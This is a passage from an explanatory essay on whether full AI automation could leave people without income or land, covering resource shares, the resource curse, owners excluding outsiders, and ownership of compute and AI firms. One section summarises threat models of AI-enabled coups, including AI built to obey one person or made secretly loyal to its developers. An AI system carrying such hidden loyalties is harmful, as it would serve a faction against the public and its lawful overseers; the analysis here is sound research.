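Smith acknowledged much of this. His argument works only if something limits the amount of AI without also limiting people. Compute could be such a limit, because human brains and muscles don't use any. Energy is different, since people need it for food, heating and transport. If anyone with enough energy could turn it into more AI, the owners of AI might bid up the price of energy until other people couldn't afford fuel, manufactured goods or even food.

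Suppose everything the doctor needs to live and work for an hour takes as much energy as running the AI engineer for an hour. If chips are cheap and only energy is scarce, engineering firms will pay almost $2,000 for that energy. The doctor earns $200 for that hour, which buys about a tenth of the energy she needs. She still has a comparative advantage in medicine, and her patients still gain by seeing her, but she can't live on what they pay.

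The answer therefore depends on what would limit the growth of AI. Smith argued that turning energy into compute is very hard and expensive. By a rule of thumb called Rock's law, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so the rising cost must come from other bottlenecks, which affect chips but not people's food. This is a good reason to expect compute to stay scarce for some time, but a weaker one under full automation, when robots could build the chip factories and mine and refine the materials. Land and energy would then be harder to expand than chips.

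In his 2026 introduction, Smith wrote that the economic danger is less that AI will take people's jobs than that "it'll gobble up all the land and energy", so he favoured some legal limits on data centres. He also gave an existing example of richer buyers taking a resource that local people need. Farming companies use most of the water in the Colorado River, which sometimes leaves nearby households short.

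### Are people like horses?

Horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but their numbers still fell steeply after motor vehicles arrived. According to Smith, horses needed stables on city land and a great deal of human care, and people found more profitable uses for both. Expensive feed was not the main reason, since calories were getting cheaper. Workers with useful skills could likewise be priced out if their upkeep uses resources that are worth more elsewhere.

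Maxwell Tabarrok, another economics writer, had argued that AGI would not make human labour worthless, and many readers responded by asking about horses. He replied that people differ from horses in three ways.

His first argument was that engines were close to perfect substitutes for horses, because they were better by about the same factor at everything a horse did. AI, by contrast, might be worth a thousand human programmers but only two human economists, so people and AI systems can specialise. A person who takes over some economics frees an AI for programming. Tabarrok noted that even workers with and without a college degree aren't perfect substitutes for each other. He conceded that specialising makes people produce more but doesn't guarantee that they earn more, because the price of what they produce could fall faster than their output rises.

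His second argument was that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. Food became much cheaper in the twentieth century, but farmers still made money because a farmer with a tractor could grow so much more of it. His third was that people own the AI systems and will spend some of the profits on things that other people make, whereas the profits from engines were mostly spent on things that horses couldn't provide.

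The first argument is less reassuring than it seems, because horses were not perfect substitutes for engines either. They could find their own fuel, heal their own injuries and produce their own replacements, but engines still replaced them. Manufacturers could increase the supply of engines much faster than breeders could increase the supply of horses. The gap is wider between AI and people, since it takes about 20 years to raise and train a person and perhaps minutes to copy a program. Whenever AI is even slightly cheaper for some task, its owners can quickly supply more of it.

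The tractor argument is stronger, but it holds only if people can afford the tractor and the field. If a robot driver gets more out of both than the farmer does, the robot's owner can outbid the farmer for them. Tabarrok's argument about spending depends on who owns the AI. Outsiders own none, so they would have to rely on the owners wanting to buy human company or handmade goods. A few thousand owners could hardly employ billions of people this way.

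The clearest difference between people and horses is that people can own things. Horses received none of the rent when city land became too valuable for stables. In case D, a person who owns an acre receives the rent from it and is five times richer after the robots arrive.

### How scarce are natural resources?

The island exaggerates how much large numbers of robots would lower wages. In Barnett's formula, the exponent *c* is also the share of all income that goes to the owners of the fixed resource, which is 50 per cent on the island. Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, estimate that less than 5 per cent of global income goes to natural resources, counting underground energy and minerals, timber, cropland and pasture.

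With *c* at 0.05, multiplying labour and capital by 100 lowers the wage by about 21 per cent, compared with 90 per cent on the island. Multiplying them by a million halves the wage, but technical progress that doubled productivity in the meantime would offset that. So if the share stayed at 5 per cent, it would take an almost unimaginable number of robots for the market alone to starve anyone.

The past half-century is also encouraging. Eden and Kuruc found no trend in the resource share over this period, even though the world's population doubled and the amount of capital grew faster still. They calculated that a 1 per cent larger population lowers income per person by about 0.03 per cent, because each person has fewer natural resources. But it also raises productivity by about 0.3 per cent in the long run, because more people have more ideas. If AI systems do research as people do, each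 extra machine would bring new ideas as well as more competition for land.

Robots could also increase the supply of some resources or make use of places where few people live, for example by building solar farms in deserts. Trammell and Patel suggested that new technology might let owners put large amounts of capital in international waters and outer space. A lot of land is also still cheap. By their figures, the price of the median American house, $411,000, would buy over 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

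This optimism rests on a weak assumption, that land's share will stay at 5 per cent. Barnett's formula automatically keeps the share constant because it treats other inputs as fairly good replacements for land. If they are poor replacements, the share rises as land becomes scarcer relative to everything else. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily other inputs can replace land. At 1, the share stays constant, and at 0, no amount of labour or capital can make up for missing land.

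Eden and Kuruc asked how low the elasticity would have to be for the resource share to rise tenfold, from about 3 to 30 per cent. If natural resources became half as plentiful relative to labour and capital, the elasticity would have to be about 0.21 or less, far below the value of about 1 that fits the past 50 years. But an economy full of robots might make resources a hundred times scarcer by the same measure. The same formula shows that an elasticity of 0.64 would then be low enough.

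Half a century of data can't easily rule that out for conditions so different from the past. Eden and Kuruc studied human populations close to today's size, and wrote that they had "little confidence" in statements about much larger ones. In economic terms, a world with a hundred robot workers for every person has a much larger population. Trammell and Patel, who cited the 5 per cent figure, thought the share might stay low for a long time but would "presumably rise to 100%" if technology approached its limits and people filled the world with solar panels and robot factories. The low share today is therefore good evidence against pricing out in the near future, but we can infer little from it about the distant future that worried Barnett most.

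The figure also leaves out urban land, and Trammell and Patel noted that the share is much higher with it included. Tenants in expensive cities already face a mild form of pricing out. But city land is valuable mainly because it is close to other people, and that closeness may matter less when nobody has to live near a job.

### Who could still afford the land?

Even if resources become much scarcer relative to everything else, their price doesn't have to rise. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, modelled an economy in which automation makes one good ever cheaper while the supply of another, such as land, is fixed. The total rent on the land is

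*pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)*

where *S* is the amount of land and *p* is its price. *M* is the economy's stock of a general resource, which people can consume directly or turn into automated goods, and *qX* is the amount they spend on those goods. The ratio *β/γ* measures how much they value land compared with consuming the general resource directly.

Suppose that *M* is 100, *β* equals *γ*, and people spend 60 on automated goods. Rent is then 40. If the goods become so cheap that people get all they want for 20, they use part of the savings to bid for land, and the rent doubles to 80. But if people respond to lower prices by buying so much more that they spend 80, the rent falls to 20. Cheap robots therefore don't always make land expensive. However, Song's model leaves out the robots' own use of land, which raised the rent in case D.

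The model also shows how much land each person ends up using once spending on automated goods has settled:

*share of land used = (1 − δ) × share of purchasing power + δ × share of land owned*

Purchasing power here excludes income from land and whatever a person spends on automated goods. *δ* is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when people care more about land. If *δ* is one half on an island of 100 acres, a person who has 0.1 per cent of the purchasing power and no land can afford to use 0.05 acres. If that person also owns one acre, they use 0.55 acres and rent out the other 0.45. If wages disappear, people with no land, investments or public support have no share of purchasing power or land, so they get nothing.

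Giving everyone an equal amount of land would usually make land use more equal, but the effect depends on whether richer or poorer people owned more of it before. Song simulated 200 people and measured inequality in their use of land with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everybody has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. When the people with the most money also owned the most land, equalising land ownership cut the coefficient from about 0.23 to 0.12. When the people with the least money owned the most land, the two inequalities had cancelled out, so equalising the land raised the coefficient from 0 to 0.12. The second pattern may describe farmers with little cash but secure fields, who would lose their one protection if a reform spread their land among richer people.

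Owning a home might not give the same protection. Trammell and Patel pointed out that the poorest half of Americans hold about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes. Most of the value of an ordinary house comes from the building and from being near other people, and they expected both to matter less after automation. A family with a house on a small plot could live there and grow some vegetables, but might not own enough land to feed itself or live on the rent. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

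## Would the owners keep others out, and could they?

People with no wages, land or savings would have to live on whatever the owners, or the governments that tax the owners, chose to give them. Today owners and governments have selfish reasons to keep other people alive and fairly prosperous, because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. Full automation would weaken all of these reasons.

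Owners would, by definition, not need outsiders as workers. They would not need them as customers either, because they could sell to each other, as in case D. Giving outsiders money to spend would not change this. dr_s imagined an owner whose robots make a product called A. If the government taxed this owner and gave the money to citizens, who spent it on A, the owner would get the money back but lose the goods. If the owner traded A for other owners' products instead, the owner would get something useful in return.

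Governments that tax people's work gain revenue from schools, hospitals and roads, because these make people more productive. They gain much less if most of their revenue comes from a few companies that run on AI. Rulers also need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI and humanoid robots end this need, so that a country's military power no longer depends on its population size. Elites would then have no incentive to support a universal basic income (a regular cash payment from the state to everyone) and might abolish public education. Carvalho considers this catastrophe unlikely but worth preparing for.

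Automation also changes what people can gain by force. Today, more than half of income in a country like the United States goes to workers, so a conqueror who killed or expelled the inhabitants would destroy most of the country's economic value. Under full automation, nearly all income would come from land, materials and machines, which a conqueror could seize and use without the inhabitants.

Owners with no use for outsiders would have one less reason to help them, but that alone wouldn't give the owners a reason to harm them. They might still support outsiders out of sympathy, habit or a wish to be admired, especially if doing so took very little of what they owned.

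### What sharing would cost

In case D, the robots raise the island's harvest from 100 units to 1,000. Suppose ten owners have all the robots and land. Before the robots, an islander with one acre had an income of 1 unit. Giving that much to each of the 90 outsiders would take 90 units, or 9 per cent of the harvest, and leave each owner with 91 units. Keeping the outsiders barely alive, on 0.4 units each, would take 3.6 per cent. If the harvest then grew another hundredfold, restoring the outsiders' old income would take less than 0.1 per cent.

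Even at such prices, a single generous owner would have to give a great deal to support all the outsiders. On the island, that owner would have about 100 units and would need to give away 90 of them. In dr_s's scenario, 10,000 owners face roughly eight billion outsiders, or 800,000 each. Paying every outsider £5,000 a year would cost £40 trillion. If every owner gave a tenth of their income, the owners would need a combined income of £400 trillion. If only one owner gave a tenth, and all had equal incomes, the combined income would have to be 10,000 times larger. Growth might eventually make a single donor sufficient, but the outsiders would need food in the meantime, and the other owners would have to let the donor's food through.

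Competition among owners could also discourage giving. Suppose an owner who reinvests everything grows 50 per cent richer each year, while a rival gives away 9 per cent of each year's income and grows 45.5 per cent richer. After 20 years, the first owner is about 1.8 times as rich as the second. That gap would matter to owners who compete for land or fear each other's armies. But it is this large only if the outsiders' income rises along with the economy. If the rival instead gives away a fixed amount each year, starting at 9 per cent of income, the rival ends up only about 9 per cent poorer than the first owner.

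Land is a stronger temptation for the owners. Suppose instead that the ten owners have all the robots but only 10 acres, while each of the 90 outsiders still holds one acre. The owners have four options.

| What the owners do | Owners' total income | Income of each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the outsiders alone on their land | 315 | 1 |
| Rent the outsiders' land at the market price | 546 | 5.05 |
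| Take the land and give each outsider 1 unit | 910 | 1 |
| Take the land and give nothing | 995 | 0 |

In the second and third rows, the outsiders work alongside the robots. In the last row, the owners have driven them off.

Taking the land and handing out food earns the owners 364 units more than paying rent for it. Letting the outsiders starve would earn the owners only another 85. Owners who felt some sympathy might therefore take all the land and still feed the outsiders. The outsiders would eat as well as they did before the robots, but they would lose the rent that could have made them five times richer. They would also have nothing to live on if the owners' heirs stopped providing food.

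The island exaggerates this temptation because half of its income goes to land. If land's share were 5 per cent, the upper end of Eden and Kuruc's estimate for natural resources, owners with a tenth of the land could produce about 89 per cent as much as they could with all of it. They would have less reason to fight for the rest, at least until land became much scarcer relative to robots.

### The intelligence curse

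In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) predicted that powerful states and companies would stop investing in people once AI could replace their labour. In their view, powerful organisations look after ordinary people because they produce taxes and profits, and because they can threaten an organisation's power by voting or revolting. AI would remove the first reason and may weaken the second. For example, parents might still want human teachers, but nobody with money would gain by funding the schools.

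The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler who can sell oil does not need a productive population to tax. Drago and Laine reported that oil provides about 30 per cent of state revenue in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. In the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, corporate taxes provided only 11.5 per cent in 2022. They wrote that a rise in that share towards the oil states' levels would be a sign that the intelligence curse was taking hold. They expected the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse, because an oil industry still needs some workers and because oil runs out, which gives rulers a reason to develop other industries.

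Norway shows that the curse isn't inevitable. It had a stable democracy and a capable, honest bureaucracy before it found oil, and its national fund now holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine doubted that many countries could copy it, because few have institutions that good.

### Does oil make rulers less accountable?

Political scientists disagree about how much oil affects democracy. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, Haber and Menaldo (2011) used data from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign that resource income undermines democracy. They allowed for permanent differences between countries, in effect comparing each country with itself over time. They also plotted resource income against democracy in 53 resource-reliant countries. As resource income rose, democracy tended to fall in eight countries and rise in 19, with no clear pattern in the other 26.

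In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reran the analysis with the same data and reached a different conclusion about recent decades. For most of the two centuries, oil hardly mattered. Only four countries produced at least $100 worth per person (in 2007 dollars) in 1949, compared with 49 in 2006. Until the 1970s, a few international companies also kept most of the profits from poorer countries' oil. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. By one estimate that Andersen and Ross cited, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974.

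Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil did so at more than twice the rate of oil producers. When Andersen and Ross counted only countries with at least $500 of oil income per person as producers, the difference was fivefold. They also objected to judging oil's effect from the 53 resource-reliant countries alone, because the oil states among them became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy in the same years.

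Oil income had a modest effect on democracy, which Andersen and Ross measured on a scale from 0 to 100. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person lowered a country's score over five years by about 1 point if they assumed that oil's effect changed in 1980, and by 4.7 points if they assumed it changed in 1984. After 1984, oil explained only about 3 per cent of the changes in oil producers' scores. They thought nationalisation probably caused the shift around 1980 but said they could not prove it.

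A country's government can also affect how much oil the country produces, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. *The Long-Run Effects of Oil Wealth on Development* (Cassidy, 2019) addresses this by using the location of sedimentary basins, where oil can form, because governments don't choose their geology. Cassidy still found that oil held back democracy and the state's ability to raise taxes, and that it increased corruption. But oil also raised income per person, and Cassidy found no evidence that it led to more coup attempts, political purges or civil conflict.

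The effect of an oil discovery on a country's politics seems to depend a great deal on what the country was like beforehand. Masi and Ricciuti's *Oil discoveries and democracy* compared each of 12 countries that made giant discoveries from the 1970s onwards with a weighted mix of similar countries that made none. In most cases democracy suffered in the long run, but countries that were already highly democratic were unaffected. Swenson and Schmoll's *Ballots over Barrels* found that a huge recent discovery in Guyana had not fundamentally changed the country's politics.

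Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies and concluded that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian regimes last longer. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, agreed that substantial evidence supports this but saw no consensus on whether a general political resource curse exists. If AI income works like oil income, a dictator who collects it will be harder to remove, while an established democracy may well survive. The comparison probably understates the danger, because even the richest oil state needs people to run its hospitals, offices and army.

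### Do rulers neglect people they don't need?

A ruler can be undemocratic and still provide for the population. Long-serving autocrats governed both Oman and Equatorial Guinea, and each country received slightly more than $8,000 a year per person from oil and other resources between 1995 and 2014. Both rulers could have afforded to share this money, but only Oman's shared much of it. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained extremely poor while the president's circle kept the money.

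To explain these figures, Eibl and Hertog (2023) proposed in *From Rents to Welfare* that rulers with oil money share it when they fear being overthrown. In the 1960s and 1970s, Oman's rulers faced left-wing movements that wanted to overthrow them. Generous public services could reduce support for such movements, and oil money let the government pay for both services and soldiers, while poorer governments have to choose between the two.

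To test this idea, Eibl and Hertog looked at oil-rich countries where an organised movement tried to take over the central government. They compared each country with a weighted mix of oil-rich countries that faced no such movement but had developed similarly beforehand. Over the next 15 years, the threatened governments reduced inequality in health and education, and secondary school enrolment rose 15 percentage points above the comparison. Such threats had no consistent benefit in countries without oil, and separatist movements had none even in countries with oil, perhaps because better schools do little to satisfy people who want their own state.

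This evidence supports part of Drago and Laine's argument, since rulers who didn't need taxes from their people seem to have helped them out of fear. It doesn't establish that unthreatened rulers neglect their people. Eibl and Hertog wrote that their method could not show whether unthreatened rulers with oil provide less than rulers without it. Many earlier studies found that resource wealth harms health and education, but most compared oil states with other countries at the same income level. Because oil raises income, they were comparing newly rich oil states with countries that had been rich for much longer. A few studies that avoided this problem found that resources improved human development.

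Oman's left-wing movements had almost disappeared by the late 1970s, yet the government still provides generous services. Eibl and Hertog suggested that welfare programmes tend to last because abolishing them would give an opposition something to rally around. Drago and Laine doubted that the threat of opposition would still protect these programmes under advanced AI, which could help a ruler detect plots early and put down uprisings with cheap drones. Outsiders in scattered enclaves would also be in a weak position because they would resemble separatists more than a movement that might seize the capital, and oil-rich rulers have not consistently raised welfare in response to separatists.

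### The people whom governments already support

Trammell and Ho (2026) pointed out in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that essentially every developed country already transfers large sums to elderly, disabled and destitute people who do little or no paid work. They argued that this support could continue indefinitely because taxpayers enforce payment on each other. If one rich person evades taxes, other people's taxes fund the courts that enforce the debt, and each taxpayer keeps paying because they would face the same enforcement. The recipients don't need to produce anything for this to work.

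Owners could in principle do the same without a government, for example by agreeing to trade only with owners who make a yearly payment to everyone else. Trammell and Ho called this a philanthropic equilibrium, and knew of nobody who proposed relying on it. A crisis or a new bargain among the owners could disrupt it. If they all agreed to stop the payments, every owner would be richer, and the people who lost their income would have no say. A tax is safer as long as the people who receive the money can vote on it.

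Commenters on *The benevolence of the butcher* disagreed about how today's support came about. dr_s credited strikes, protests and the fear of communism, and argued that elites with loyal killer robots would not have needed to compromise. A commenter replied that some members of the elite had sincerely believed in reform, and that old and sick people gained support without striking, partly because the working poor sympathised with them. dr_s answered that sympathy is rarely enough, since many people, including some of the country's founders, disliked American slavery, but it took industrialisation and a war to end it.

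Pensions and disability benefits show that societies will support people who produce nothing. But most pensioners used to work, most workers expect to grow old, and disabled people have relatives who work and vote. Under full automation, the working majority that now pays for these benefits would itself need support, and a small group of owners would have to pay for nearly everyone.

### Could the owners defy the state?

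Christiano objected to dr_s's title because people who live on taxes do not rely on the butcher's benevolence, since states collect taxes by threatening force and democratic states answer to voters. If labour lost its value, people could still vote for a government that taxed or owned capital and used the proceeds to support them.

Christiano also questioned whether the owners could simply withdraw. Outsiders who kept their land and equipment, as in case A, could build AGI later. The owners could prevent this only by controlling the natural resources, so he saw the scenario as a violent takeover rather than a peaceful secession. He compared it to American defence contractors using their weapons to overthrow the government, which is possible in theory but nowhere near feasible in practice.

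dr_s expected something more gradual. Today even the worst tyrant can't kill most of the population, because the state would collapse. (Another commenter noted an exception for tyrannies that live by selling natural resources.) Companies likewise hold back because they fear competitors, boycotts and the law. Once the powerful no longer need anyone else, dr_s argued, institutions might survive for a while out of inertia, but owners and officials would slowly discover how much they could get away with. The owners could use lobbying and influence over regulators instead of violence, and the government would listen because it needed their products to run its own AGI. If desperate people revolted, the owners could then claim to be defending the law.

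Christiano replied that if power always followed practical usefulness, as this argument implies, workers would have taken over the factories long ago. Shareholders don't run the factories they own. Their power consists almost entirely of legal title and the expectation that the police and courts will uphold it. He also did not believe that American democracy survives mainly because labour receives 60 per cent of income rather than none. He added that reliable AI might even strengthen elected governments, because machines that follow the law leave officials less room to ignore it.

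dr_s thought the two groups faced very different risks. A worker who considers revolution today has a fairly decent life to lose, needs a great many allies and might end up under a worse regime. Owners with obedient robots would need few allies and would hardly be in danger themselves.

Christiano's reply refutes the claim that people must lose political power once their labour is worthless, but it doesn't show that they would keep that power. He listed several ways governments would have to adapt. For example, he thought that current capital gains taxes would raise too little money, and that the typical person's income could fall far below the average if governments failed to fix this.

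His argument about takeover also depends on who owns the resources when automation arrives. If outsiders hold most of the land and mines, the owners would need an army to take them. If the owners have already bought the land, as in case D, the ordinary police would protect their claim, and the owners would only have to stop voters from taxing it. Buying the land is slower than seizing it, but it involves no obvious act of aggression that might unite people against the owners.

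### How quickly could outsiders catch up?

Christiano's point that others could build AGI later is stronger if they could do it quickly. The best evidence is how far today's followers are behind the leaders. Open-weight models are AI models anyone can download and run on their own computers. In December 2026, Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models that companies offer to the public. The best American open-weight model was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity skills at six to seven months.

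These lags are short compared with the years that people might survive on stored food, savings and existing farms. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles about every four months, as METR's recent measurements suggest, a model three months behind can complete tasks about 60 per cent as long as the leading model can. But the comparison leaves out models that companies keep to themselves. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI have internal models far more powerful than their public ones. A group that intended to shut everyone else out would also stop selling access to its best systems, so rivals could no longer study what those systems produce.

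Outsiders would also need chips to run whatever software they had. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work. If a country with China's industry is this far behind in hardware, a poor country or a group of unemployed people would be much further behind. They might be able to download a model as good as the owners' but lack the chips to run enough copies of it.

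How much a delay matters depends on what the outsiders need the machines for. Suppose robots can double their number every year and the outsiders start three years after the owners. As long as both sides have enough materials, the owners will always have eight times as many robots. The outsiders could still feed and house themselves well, since that takes only a certain number of robots. But they would be at a serious disadvantage in a war, where the ratio between the two sides matters.

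The owners could also use a three-year lead to buy or seize the ore, energy and chip factories that the outsiders need, leaving the outsiders' robots unable to multiply at all. Trammell and Patel warned that when growth depends on capital alone, the country that attracts the most capital might soon outgrow the rest of the world combined and threaten it militarily. Short lags are therefore most reassuring if several rival companies and countries reach full automation at about the same time and none can block the others' supplies, though even then most people might own no share in any of the rivals.

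### Armies that need no soldiers

Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many people, who can refuse, desert or warn the authorities. A commenter on dr_s's post observed that an automated army "doesn't snitch", so a person who fully controlled one would not have to keep thousands of plotters quiet.

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has analysed the danger that AI could enable a coup by replacing the soldiers, officials and experts whose cooperation a coup now requires. A head of state might have military systems built to obey one person instead of the law. The people who build AI for an army might secretly make it loyal to themselves. A small group might keep the most capable systems from everyone else and use them to plan and carry out a coup.

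Christiano agreed that a coup is easier when nobody has to coordinate large numbers of people. But he noted that governments have the right and the motive to stop rich people from building private armies. If Elon Musk started making thousands of automated tanks for himself, the federal government would get involved even today. The commenter worried more about the government's own forces, and imagined a country whose armed forces automate to keep up with other countries, giving generals broad control over the machines. A president who has lost an election then claims fraud, and the president's faction wins the civil war that follows because its opponents can't fight drones. The commenter thought this was unlikely in any particular country but feared it might happen in one or two within about 15 years.

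It may make little difference to outsiders whether companies or the state end up in control. dr_s imagined that the American military secures AGI early and remains as powerful as the largest companies. The economy then consists of robotic mines, robotic factories and a robotic army, none of which needs the former working class. Outsiders' security would depend on whether they could still influence the people in charge of the army, for example through checks on who may command it.

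Automated force would also let the owners keep others out with few resources. In case D, one robot adds only about 0.05 units to the harvest, so giving an outsider 1 unit of food would leave the owners with the same amount of food as moving 20 robots out of farming. If fewer than 20 robot guards per outsider were enough to keep the outsiders away, the owners would lose less food by guarding against them than by feeding them. Automation therefore reduces what the owners must give up either to help outsiders or to repress them, and their choice would depend more on what they cared about and feared than on what resources they had.

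### The power to destroy

Outsiders might keep some power even without jobs or an army. Trammell and Patel argued that power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. AI could spread this ability widely, for example by helping more people to engineer biological weapons. They did not want anyone to be able to "bring the world to its knees", but thought that with some imagination a society could give people enough power to demand a say in its laws. They compared this to going to the gym, which people started doing when they no longer got exercise from physical work. Trammell and Ho gave a deliberately extreme example, in which each citizen owns some machines and can shut them down, much as workers can now go on strike.

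The island example shows that such a threat protects outsiders only if defending against it would take more of the harvest than giving them a share. If the outsiders could destroy 200 units of the harvest, the owners would do better to give them 90 units than to suffer the attack. But if five robot guards for each outsider could prevent the attack, the guards would use only about 23 units, and the owners would keep more by using guards instead.

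Fear of a home-made virus could also make the owners more hostile. Eibl and Hertog found that governments facing organised movements became more repressive, including the oil-rich ones that improved their schools and hospitals. Owners would have a strong reason to watch outsiders, keep them away from laboratories, and perhaps confine them. The virus might also kill far more outsiders than owners, since the owners could retreat to isolated estates where robots did all the work.

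## How does this resemble the concentration of economic power?

A few people and companies already hold a great deal of economic power. They may own most of the wealth, dominate a market, control something their rivals need, or have unusual influence over the government. Each of these would help a group cut others off from resources. But a monopolist needs customers and an employer needs workers, so neither gains by making everyone else destitute, whereas owners who have fully automated production can do without customers or workers.

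### Market share

Suppose ten people would pay £1, £2, £3 and so on up to £10 for a meal that costs £1 to make. If many companies compete, the price falls to about £1 and everyone can eat. A monopolist makes the most profit, £25, by charging £6. Five people buy the meal and the other five go without, although four of them would have paid more than it cost to make. This resembles exclusion because people lose access to something that a company could easily supply.

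But the monopolist's £25 comes from its customers. If all ten lost their incomes, its profit would be zero. Similarly, the only employer in a town can pay workers less than they add to output, but it has to pay them enough to keep them alive and at work. Owners under full automation don't depend on customers or workers in these ways.

Outsiders can also lose everything without any monopoly. In case D, many people owned land and robots and competed, yet a landless worker still couldn't afford to eat. Breaking up a robot monopoly would make meals cheaper, but a person with no income couldn't afford one at either £6 or £1. Competition would help mainly by making it harder for owners to act together. If one owner refused to deal with a farming village, another might still sell it tractors for some of its land or ore.

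### Control of an input that rivals need

A company that owns the only railway to a port has power over every exporter in the region. It can charge high fees, or refuse to carry a rival's goods and take over the rival's customers. Compute is the input that everyone in AI needs. Epoch AI estimated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* reports that the total has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, so these shares describe a much smaller stock than exists today.

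Some leading AI developers own very little of the compute they use. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which counts compute in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The supplier information comes from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of that compute |
|---|---|---|
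| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

The ranking is uncertain because Google DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Epoch AI also found that most of the world's AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers, though their share may grow quickly.

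Anthropic is an example of this dependence. In filings for a share offering, it disclosed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami 2026, *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*). It has promised to spend at least $121 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity (Lichtenberg 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO*). Both companies sell AI models that compete with Anthropic's, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that Google and Amazon might put their own need for compute first.

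For now, Amazon and Google earn a lot by renting chips to their rival Anthropic, so cutting it off would cost them money. This could change if they found a more profitable use for the chips. Anthropic would then be in the same position as a tenant farmer whose landlord can earn more from robots. The consequences are worse for people, who may die if they lose their land and food, than for a company, which goes bankrupt if it loses its compute.

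The scenario requires a single group of owners, but five rival companies own most of the chips, and the companies that develop some of the best models have to rent from them. Owning chips also doesn't give anyone control of farmland or water. These figures would be more worrying if the same few people controlled the models, the chips and the energy to run them, and if robots could use all three to produce food and weapons.

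### Shares and votes

Anthropic began selling shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. The offering raised $81.3 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. By Lichtenberg's account, Amazon now owns 14.6 per cent of Anthropic and Google 13.4 per cent, but their shares carry no votes. The seven co-founders keep control through a company they set up, which owns a single special share. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026) reported that this company would have 50.1 per cent of the votes.

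OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a share offering in June 2026, the last of three leading AI companies to do so, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). A non-profit foundation controls OpenAI. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) gives that value for the end of 2025 and reports that the foundation gave about $41 million in grants that year. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, put the foundation's stake at 26 per cent and Microsoft's at 27 per cent, but only the foundation appoints the board. Later fundraising may have changed these percentages.

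Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026) reports that when OpenAI filed to go public, its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued that a handful of companies or governments shouldn't control AI. Selling shares to the public does little to prevent such concentration if the founders keep voting control. Dividends could still keep the other shareholders alive, as long as the people in control kept paying dividends or a court could force them to.

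High share prices also don't guarantee that AI companies will keep most of the gains from AI. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, told Patel in an interview that most of the benefits of electricity went to the people and businesses that used it, while social media companies kept much of the profit from their platforms. Imas thought AI would be more like electricity if open models stayed only six to nine months behind the best models. In that case, people could share in the gains by owning a little of every company, but they would need savings to invest.

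### How unequal is wealth?

The Gini coefficient runs from 0, for perfect equality, to almost 1. In a society that consists of a rich group and a poor group, with equal incomes inside each group, it is the rich group's share of income minus its share of the population. If the rich group is 10 per cent of the population and receives 60 per cent of income, the coefficient is 0.5.

Trammell and Patel reported that the American Gini coefficient is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If wages disappeared and everyone held the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth, with a coefficient of about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

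They expected the true figure to be even higher, because company shares will probably gain more from automation than the ordinary houses that make up much of poorer people's wealth. The coefficient for American households' ownership of public shares is above 0.9. The richest 1 per cent own 54 per cent of these shares and the poorest half own 1 per cent. In 2022, 42 per cent of Americans owned none.

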